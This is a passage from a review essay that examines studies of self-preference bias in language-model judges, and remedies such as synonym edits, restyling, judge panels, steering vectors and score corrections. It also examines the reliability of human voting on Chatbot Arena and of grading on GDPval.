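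Some of the gain could also come from dropping the conflicting verdicts, which can raise a judge's measured accuracy when it becomes less consistent. If a judge is right on 27 of 100 pairs and the new wording makes 15 of its wrong verdicts depend on answer order, dropping those pairs raises its accuracy from 27% to 32% (27 of 85). Mahbub and Feng report how often each judge contradicted itself on the original answers, which is not enough to rule this out.

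### Did the synonyms make the answer worse?

A judge might also favor an edited answer less because the edit made it worse. To check, the researchers had each judge grade edited answers by other models, in pairs that included none of its own. Every judge reacted much more strongly to the edit when the answer was its own. OpenAI's o3, which they used as a stand-in for a human grader, also found little change in quality.

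They then hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the edit, without knowing which version was which. Five people judged each answer, and the 2,500 judgments showed no significant preference for either version. A sample of that size should detect a preference of between 2 and 4 percentage points, depending on how similarly the five people voted, so a large drop in quality seems unlikely.

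The third-party test is good evidence that something specific to the judge's own text matters, but that need not be recognition. Judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them. Replacing a word in a model's own answer with a synonym swaps a word the model was likely to choose for a less likely one. This makes the answer less predictable to that model in particular, while it may be just as predictable to another judge. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small edits from methods that use this effect to detect a model's text. Their third-party test can't distinguish between a judge no longer recognising its answer and the answer only becoming less predictable to it.

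### Gains on wrong answers and losses on right ones

The results so far cover only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. An evaluator cares about all the verdicts, including those where the judge was right to choose itself. Mahbub and Feng made the same two-word edit on those pairs too, and give the change in accuracy over all pairs with exactly one correct answer:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy |
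|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Accuracy rose for six judges and fell for three. The average change was +0.8, or +0.2 without Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers give no margins of error, so several of the smaller changes could be noise.

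Mistral shows how a gain can disappear. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points where its own answer was wrong, yet its overall accuracy slipped. Let w be the share of pairs on which the judge's own answer is wrong, g the gain in accuracy on those pairs, and l the loss on the others. Then

overall change = w × g − (1 − w) × l

If Mistral was wrong on 40% of pairs, the gain on those pairs added 2.7 points overall. For the overall change to be −0.26, Mistral must then have lost about 4.9 points on the other 60%, where its answer was right.

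DeepSeek-V3's own answer was wrong on only about 34% of pairs, so it had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to lose. If the published changes are in percentage points, its accuracy on the pairs where its own answer was right must have fallen by at least 4.2 points, and by more given the gain on the other pairs.

Disguising a judge's own answer can make its verdict less accurate even when the edit preserves the meaning. On a hard question, the judge may misread the passage and lean slightly towards a rival's wrong answer. If it recognises its own text, its preference for that text can correct the verdict. For a model that is right two times out of three, favouring its own answer is a bit like trusting a source with a good record.

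Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonym replacement is stable and preserves justified self-preference. They contrast it with activation steering, which edits a model's internal state and did more damage to correct verdicts. Their conclusion seems too favourable for the strongest judges. Only three of their five main judges (Scout, Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) had shown marked harmful self-preference, and two of those three became less accurate overall after synonym replacement.

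Llama-3.1-8B's large gain is also puzzling, because the model chose its own answers too rarely to begin with and showed no net self-preference when Roytburg and colleagues retested it on these questions. Some of the gain could come from a change in which pairs passed the order check.

### Putting the rival's answer in the judge's style

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. On pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, this made judges pick out and prefer their own answer more often, which lowered their accuracy. The researchers had expected the opposite, because removing the difference in style altogether should help more than changing two words.

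They attribute this to shared belief. Without stylistic differences, the two answers still make different claims, and the judge chooses the one it agrees with, usually its own. This would also explain the rise in recognition, because a model asked which answer it wrote can reasonably guess the one it agrees with.

Agreement with the content explains why self-preference survives the paraphrase, but it's less clear why self-preference should grow. Suppose the judge favors its own answer by a margin of a + s, where a comes from agreeing with the content and s is a bonus for its own style. Once the rival's answer has the same style, both answers get the bonus, and the margin falls to a. The judge agreed with its own answer just as much before the paraphrase, so agreement alone should not raise the margin above a + s.

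One possible explanation is that judges give content more weight when the styles match, which is close to Mahbub and Feng's view. Another is that the paraphrase weakened the rival's answer. The judge had to restate the case for an option it had rejected, and it may have blurred the details that made the case convincing. The third-party test and the human check were about synonyms, so they don't settle this. Showing a different judge both versions of the rival's answer would be a simple way to check.

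A further experiment tested whether style or belief had more influence on the judge's choice. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote a reason for the judge's wrong one. The judge then had to choose between the option it had picked before, now defended in the rival's words, and the option it had rejected, now defended in its own words.

The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with a reason they had written. The two weaker judges instead stuck more firmly to their wrong option once the rival had argued for it. Mahbub and Feng read the first result as evidence that strong judges recognise and favour their own writing, even when it argues against their earlier choice.

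The quality of the reasons could explain both results. Strong models generally write better reasons than their rivals and weak models write worse ones, so a judge that followed the better argument would behave the same way. When only the three stronger models supplied the reasons, the judge still shifted towards its own writing, but by less. So style probably has some influence of its own, but we would not use this experiment to estimate how much.

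### Restyling code

Evaluators can check more strictly that a rewrite has kept the meaning when the answer is code, because they can run both versions. Mahbub and Feng had Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B judge their own programs against those of six other models on tasks from MBPP+. They selected pairs in which the judge's program was wrong and the other model's was right. They then used Qwen3-Coder-480B to change the style of the code, for instance by turning explicit loops into more compact expressions, while leaving the comments unchanged. They discarded the 2% of rewrites whose outputs on the test cases differed from the original's.

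Across the 12 combinations of judge and rival, accuracy rose in eight and stayed the same in four. Llama-3.3-70B improved most. Some of its results, together with how often it recognised its own code, were:

| Rival | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, restyled | Recognition, original | Recognition, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
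| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are consistent with very small samples. The rise against Llama 3.2 1B, for example, looks like a change from four to five correct verdicts out of six. Across all six rivals combined, though, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy seems to have improved substantially, from about 30% to 46% on roughly 105 pairs.

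Lost recognition can't explain much of that improvement. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy more than doubled while recognition stayed at about 14%. When Llama-3.1-70B judged its own code against Mistral 7B's, restyling raised its self-recognition from 33.3% to 55.6% but didn't change its accuracy. Perhaps the new style made bugs easier to see, or made a faulty solution look less like the one the judge would have written. A third-party judge could help separate these explanations, since making bugs easier to see should help any judge.

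The published code results also leave out pairs where the judge's own program was correct. Given what happened on the reading questions, we can't assume the gains would carry over to all pairs.

### Rewriting both answers

In these experiments, the researchers edited only the judge's own answer in each pair, so anyone using the method has to know which answer that is. The organiser of a benchmark usually knows, but could then avoid the editing by giving the pair to a different judge. If the texts come from a mixed or unknown source, there may be no way to tell which one to edit, and the answer of a rival model trained on the judge's outputs could sound more like the judge than the judge's own edited answer does.

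One-sided editing also treats the two systems unequally, because any harm from the edit falls only on the judge's model. In a ranking of many systems, that harm would count against the model every time it judged its own answers. Passing every answer through the same third model would avoid both problems, and the organiser would not need to know which model wrote which answer. Mahbub and Feng did not test this and list it as an open question.

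*Beyond the Surface* had already tried something similar in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers to open-ended requests in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. The study measured self-preference as a judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other models gave them. With the attractive style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Larger models started with less self-preference, but theirs fell too, from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B.

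Self-preference fell when a third model rewrote both answers, but rose when the judge rewrote only its rival's answer. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare the results directly, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the judge's paraphrase had weakened the rival's answer. When the same model rewrites both answers, much of the effect of any lost quality should cancel out in the comparison.

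*Beyond the Surface* compares win rates, so its figures don't show that verdicts became more correct. A judge can match the panel's win rate while disagreeing with it on many individual pairs. If the panel prefers model A's answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the judge prefers it in the other 50, the measured self-preference is zero even though every verdict conflicts. The panel is also a substitute for ground truth. In a check on 100 original answers, a panel of three models agreed with human annotators on 74%.

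The study's check that rewriting kept the meaning was also fairly loose. It compared numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, and the two sets largely overlapped. A rewrite that changed a date or dropped a "not" might barely change a text's representation, yet it could make a correct answer wrong. A capable rewriter may also fix a mistake that the judge was supposed to find. For programs, an evaluator can compare outputs, as Mahbub and Feng did. There is no equally easy test for prose, though comparing the final answer before and after the rewrite would catch the worst cases.

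It is uncertain whether any rewrite would hide the author from the strongest current models. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI paraphrase a person's text only partly protected the person from being identified, because clues in the content remained. They tested text by human authors, who differ far more in what they write about than two models answering the same question do. Still, replacing two words with synonyms will probably not stop a judge from recognizing Claude if it can do so by how Claude treats an opposing argument. The judges in Mahbub and Feng's study date from 2024 and 2025, and the edit might be less effective against newer models.

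Even completely disguising an answer would not make a judge better at the subject. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 cases in which a judge's mark for a real student's mathematics solution had been at least two points off. Rewriting the solutions in a standard format, with the logic unchanged, left 64 of the marks just as seriously wrong and made only two exactly right. Some of the eight that improved might have done so on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had picked cases with large errors. These judges had no answers of their own to favour, and most of their mistakes came from failing to follow the students' reasoning, which changing the wording would not fix.

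## Replacing the judge, pooling judges or correcting its scores

An evaluator can replace the judge, combine the verdicts of several judges, or adjust a judge's scores afterwards, all without changing the answers.

The simplest of these guards is to bar a judge from comparisons that include its own answers. GPT-5 could then compare Claude with Gemini, but not itself with either. This stops GPT-5 from favouring itself, though a closely related judge might still favour it, and grading may be less accurate if GPT-5 was the best judge available.

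### Judges from the same family

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, measures whether judges also favour models from their own family. Twelve models from five families both produced answers and judged them. The judges used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, so they never compared two answers directly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program should pass. Running the programs gave the true result for each of 5,685 tests.

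The researchers looked at tests that a program had failed and counted how often a judge marked them as passed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its rate for programs from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A second ratio covers programs by the judge's relatives:

| Judge | Ratio for its own programs | Ratio for relatives' programs |
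|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.94 |

GPT-oss-120B scored GPT-5 more generously than itself, and Claude Haiku scored Claude Sonnet as generously as itself. Replacing one Claude judge with the other would therefore do little to reduce bias toward Claude models. An evaluator who excludes a judge because of self-preference should probably exclude its whole model family.

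GPT-5's ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is. Its rate for its own programs can't exceed 100%, so its rate for unrelated models can't have been above 5%. It was also the most accurate judge, giving the right verdict on 97% of all tests. Some of the gap may come from harder cases, since a strong model's bugs tend to be subtler. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often the 12 judges had misjudged them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-oss-120B's was only 1.1, which is no clear sign of self-preference.

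Whether excluding a model from judging its own programs raises accuracy depends on the substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next best judge after GPT-5, was right on 95% of all tests. It could still be better than GPT-5 at judging GPT-5's own programs, but we can't tell from its overall accuracy.

### Judges grading their own students

A judge may also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies against each other on two standard sets of questions.

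To measure the bias, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The excess for that student is

excess = (W(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

The leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average of the two rates, A, is 50% and the excess is 20%.

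For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. All the large scores involve Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama rate similar answers highly. A score near zero means only that the two judges agree about the students. Both could be biased towards the same student, and the score can't detect this because it uses no ground truth.

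The researchers then replaced the judges or the teachers with related models, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can pass through two rounds of training almost in full. The smaller score in the last row may reflect the older judges' lower ability rather than a weaker preference. If their verdicts are closer to random, both students' win rates move towards 50% and the score shrinks.

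Leakage rose steadily as the judge supplied a larger share of the training data, and no share was clearly safe. Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from.

When shown one answer at a time, the judges correctly identified whether it came from their own student 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A small trained classifier, however, told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. The students' answers had kept some of each teacher's style, and a judge could apparently respond to that style without recognising its source. Excluding judges for this reason would require knowing what each model learned from, which developers rarely disclose.

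### When a majority helps

An evaluator who can't find one unrelated judge can ask several and follow the majority. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and never declare a tie. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If the three judges always give the same verdict, the majority verdict is always unanimous and is right 70% of the time. A unanimous verdict from the independent judges would be right 93% of the time.

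Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model that covers the cases in between. The chance q that a judge is right varies from pair to pair, with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With three judges and p = 0.7, the model gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
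| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

They measured ρ by sampling several verdicts from the same judge on LLMBar. It was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, so asking the same judge again adds very little. Predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and 0.8 points when they used the measured correlations, although part of that improvement comes from calculating the correlations on the same votes.

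Their Qwen3-1.7B example is less helpful. The judge scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, which they give as evidence that correlated errors limit the gains. But this judge was wrong more often than right, and a majority vote amplifies whichever answer the judges usually choose, so three independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44.5%.

Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Pombal and colleagues found shared errors another way, by looking only at criteria that every model's answer had failed. Every "passed" verdict on those criteria is a mistake, so agreement beyond chance must come from shared mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, judges from five families scored 0.15 on the programming tests and 0.31 on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, though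 only 60 instructions qualified.

The same study tested a panel with one large judge from each family. On GPT-5's programs, the panel's ratio was 4.18, compared with 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone. On Claude Sonnet's programs, it was 1.29, compared with 1.78 when Sonnet judged alone. The panel's 4.18 may not reflect favouritism, since GPT-5 had only one vote in five and its bugs may be harder for any judge to spot. The panel's ratio of 0.41 on Gemma's programs fits this explanation, because a weaker model's bugs should be easier to find.

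This panel probably didn't judge programs more accurately than GPT-5 alone. Its members were right on 97%, 95%, 79%, 77% and 65% of tests. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, the same as the panel's best member. Shared errors would probably lower that figure. On the instruction-following benchmark, where the five members had similar accuracy, the panel was at least as accurate as the judges it replaced.

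Pombal and colleagues say that panels reduce self-preference mainly because they include accurate judges, but the regression they cite doesn't support this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their majority verdict, and it shows higher self-preference among more accurate members.

### Résumé screening

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested a panel on hiring, where an employer may screen résumés with the same model that some applicants used to write them. They took 2,245 résumés written before language models were in wide use and removed the opening summaries. Each of several models wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own version and the human one, presented in random order.

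Self-preference here is the share of choices for the model's own summary minus the share for the human one. After an adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features, it ranged from 67% to 82% among the five larger models. GPT-4o's value of 82% corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time.

The model's summaries may have been better in ways the adjustment missed, so the researchers had 18 people compare 30 pairs each. Even when people preferred the human summary, the three models tested with these judgments consistently chose their own. The evidence is limited because only three people judged each type of comparison, but it suggests that quality doesn't explain the whole preference.

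It is less clear that the models favoured their own writing in particular. After adjustment, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference between its own summaries and those of other models. The models may mostly favour machine-written prose in general. Comparing human summaries with those of a model other than the judge would test this, but the study did not include that comparison. If the preference is general, an employer who switched to another company's model would still disadvantage people who write their own résumés.

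To estimate the practical effect, the researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the judge. The judge then picked four of the ten. On average, versions with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

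They also tested two remedies. One told the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other took a majority vote between the judge and two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which showed little or no self-preference. The remaining self-preference was:

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
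| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Random votes from the two small models would achieve much of the reduction in self-preference that makes the majority vote look like the better remedy. Both would disagree with the large judge, and so overrule it, 25% of the time. This would halve self-preference, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, but a judge that was right on 80% of pairs would then be right on only 65%. The real small models may do better than chance, but the results for both remedies cover only the bias, so they don't show whether the employer would choose better candidates.

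### Changing the judge's internal activations

Researchers might be able to suppress self-preference directly if it has a recognisable pattern in the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads. They can record the activations during biased and unbiased verdicts, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model judges. The added numbers are called a steering vector.

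Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's. The majority opinion of three other models decided which summary was better, and people checked 283 of those decisions. The researchers built some vectors from average differences and others by optimisation, which adjusts the vector step by step until the judge gives the desired verdict. They also fine-tuned the judge on examples of right and wrong verdicts. These methods reversed the following shares of the judge's original choices:

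| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A fourth vector, optimised with the authors named, reversed only 23% of the wrong choices. The three successful vectors removed nearly all the harmful self-preference, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices where the judge had correctly picked its own summary.

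As with synonym replacement, the effect on accuracy depends on how common each kind of choice is. Suppose a judge wrongly chooses its own summary in 20 of 100 pairs, rightly chooses it in 50, and rightly chooses the rival's in 30, so its accuracy is 80%. The three vectors in the table would lower that to between 47% and 61%, while fine-tuning would raise it slightly, to 82%. Always choosing the rival's summary would give 50%, about the same as the vectors based on average differences.

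These figures call for some caution. In the published results, a simple reminder in the prompt reportedly reversed every correct choice of the judge's own summary and none of the wrong ones. That seems so unlikely that, in this row at least, the figure for correct choices may be the share left unchanged, not the share reversed. The researchers also describe the vectors as unstable on correct verdicts.

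### Subtracting an estimated bias

A statistical correction estimates how much a judge favours certain answers and adjusts its scores to compensate. Li and colleagues tested one version on pairs with human labels, where GPT-4 judged answers by models that had learned from it, such as Vicuna. They defined the bias as

bias = share of the student's losing answers that GPT-4 preferred − share of the rival's losing answers that GPT-4 preferred

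Calibrating GPT-4 on a separate set of examples cut the difference between the two error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7. The difference can shrink even if the judge makes more errors overall. For example, if calibration changed the rates from 35% and 17% to 30% and 23%, the difference would fall from 18 to 7 points, but the average error rate would rise from 26% to 26.5%.

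Human labels are expensive, so other corrections use models as the reference. Yang and colleagues, who studied 20 judges, decided which answers were nearly equal by averaging scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both models underrate a style that a judge uses well, the judge's preference for its own answers is partly correct, and subtracting it would add an error.

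They had each of four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. They did not use their estimates of self-preference to correct any scores. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% for one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, and so by less than 20% on average for the other three. The judges remained good at recognising the better answer when the reference scores were at least 2.5 points apart, but self-preference is more likely to change the verdict on closer pairs.

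Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one comparison can move the rating. Ten models both answered questions and judged the answers, which produced ten sets of ratings. The researchers trained a small neural network to choose K and a softened result for each comparison, so that every judge's ratings moved towards the average of all ten judges' original ratings. The network sees the meaning and style of both answers, and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to discount an answer that resembles the judge's.

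On 100 new questions with human labels, the results were:

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average over single judges | 194 | 0.651 |
| Corrected, average over single judges | 71 | 0.812 |
| Corrected without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Original ratings averaged across the ten judges | n/a | 0.89 |

The correction brought single judges' ratings closer to people's, but averaging the ten judges worked better. The method could be useful to someone who can afford to run only one judge after training. The third row shows the danger of using consensus as the target, because without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more but their ratings moved away from people's. These correlations cover only ten models, so they are fairly imprecise.

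The published procedure replaces the judge's verdict in the rating formula with the network's softened result, but it does not list the verdict among the network's inputs. If the code works as described, the corrected ratings mostly reflect what the network has learned about the answers, and the judge's opinion has little effect on them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. A consensus can also hide the bias of its own members. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without known correct verdicts, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five, had a self-preference ratio of 1.00, which suggests no bias. When the researchers removed its vote from the reference, the ratio rose to about 1.3.

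By the five-judge standard, GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, after allowing for its general strictness, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. An evaluator could subtract these amounts from the models' total scores. GPT-5 would still have come first, since it led by about eight points in the reference scores. But this correction doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

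Some methods try to separate quality from biases that judges share. In a simplified form, judge k's score for an answer is

score = aₖQ + cₖC + noise

where Q is the answer's quality, C is something irrelevant that several judges respond to, such as length, and aₖ and cₖ are the strengths of the judge's responses. Averaging many judges shrinks the noise, but it leaves C in the result unless the judges' responses to it happen to cancel. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, estimate the shared factors from the pattern of correlations between judges. Across 12 public benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores.

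The method needs no correct answers to find the factors, but it still needs a way to identify which one is quality. For numerical scores, it assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest shared variation. If length affects the judges' scores more than quality does, the method will label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

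## Anonymous comparison of AI systems by the public and by experts

Some of the human votes in the studies described so far came from Chatbot Arena, the anonymous comparison website. The site began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now called Arena. By its own count, Arena has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes.

### How a vote works

Arena's *How It Works* outlines the current procedure, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the original version in more detail. The main steps are:

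1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. If neither answer seems better, the visitor can keep talking to both models.
4. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad".
5. The platform reveals the names and draws two new models for the next vote.

Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn visitors' votes into a ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

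A visitor could get around the anonymity by asking the models who made them. Chiang and colleagues therefore used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mentioned a model or company, such as Claude or OpenAI. Arena's FAQ doesn't mention this filter, though the site may still use one. The anonymity is only partial, because a model can often be identified by its writing style, which a keyword filter can't hide.

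Revealing the names after each vote may weaken the anonymity further, because it gives the visitor labelled examples of two models' writing. Someone who has voted hundreds of times has seen many such examples. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of the votes. They identified voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.

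Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also allows developers to test unreleased models under codenames, including several versions of the same model. A developer that tests many versions and releases the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would have a win rate about 2.4 percentage points too high on average. To guard against this, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

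### Voters compared with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes on battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Their experts, who were graduate students, compared the same answers without seeing names or votes. They checked facts with tools such as search engines and took three to five minutes per pair. The agreement rates were:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
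|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers say that voters agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap averaged 14.5 points in battles against Llama but 1 point in battles against GPT-3.5, so the explanation may not apply equally to both.

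These agreement rates are also inflated because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama, its win rate was 81.2% with the voters and 89.4% with the first expert. Two graders who chose at those rates without reading the answers would agree on about 75% of pairs, slightly more than the actual 72.8%. For the second expert, agreement by chance would be about 73%, and the actual agreement was 77.8%. The exact chance levels depend on how the researchers counted ties, but the results against Llama are weak evidence that voters could pick the better answer in a particular pair.

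Like the experts, the voters put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead, but they gave it a smaller lead, as we would expect if they made more random errors. Blinding can't explain the difference, because neither group knew which model had written which answer.

Later checks suggest that the quality of votes depends on the task. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people compare programs by running them. Two experienced programmers regraded 470 comparisons and agreed with the original votes on 80.4% and 86.0% of them (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72). They agreed with each other on 83.2% (kappa of 0.67), about as often as they agreed with the voters. These votes may have been so good because anyone who runs a program can see when it crashes or behaves oddly.

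Votes on answers that draw on web searches matched expert opinion less well. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts looked at 100 examples and agreed with the users on 68% of those without ties, while chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers say they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

*SciArena* (2025) collects votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. Its developers reviewed 133 of these votes and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but ambiguous and 9.0% incorrect. The true share of incorrect votes could be higher, because the reviewers could see each vote when they judged it. Zheng and colleagues found that people often called a GPT-4 verdict reasonable even when it contradicted their own. It would be a stricter test to have reviewers vote without seeing the original choice.

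The harshest assessment comes from Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in how others collect human judgments. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had picked a winner, choosing winners at random would produce about 50% disagreement. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company chose the votes and treated ties, and we give it less weight than the studies above.

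### Professional work without labels

OpenAI's GDPval collects far fewer verdicts than Arena, but each one takes much more work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work and supply a finished product for each. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. One accounting task is to produce a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

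For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request and its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as at least as good as the professional's.

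To measure agreement between two graders, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

When one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Average agreement was 70.8%. As with the Arena votes, the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the model wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who independently preferred it 12.5% of the time, and the human the rest of the time, would agree on 78% of comparisons by chance.

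Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. They attribute this to graders more easily telling those models' work from human work, but chance agreement could produce much of this pattern. They chose not to use Cohen's kappa because their scores have a natural order. A weighted kappa would have accounted for that order by giving partial credit when two scores are close.

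The researchers also had other experts regrade GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. A single GDPval verdict is therefore quite uncertain, even though the graders are professionals who spend a long time on each one.

The researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content of the work unchanged. They warn that graders may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

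In the main comparison between models and people, blinding fails if a grader can tell that a machine did the work, even without recognising the particular model. Formatting could reveal this. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors to 64% and raised its win rate by 5 points.

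That gain could have come from better work, work that looked less like a machine's, or both. A client would dislike black squares in a report no matter who made it, so a grader who marks the report down for them isn't necessarily biased. Removing every sign of the author before grading could therefore also remove real differences in quality.

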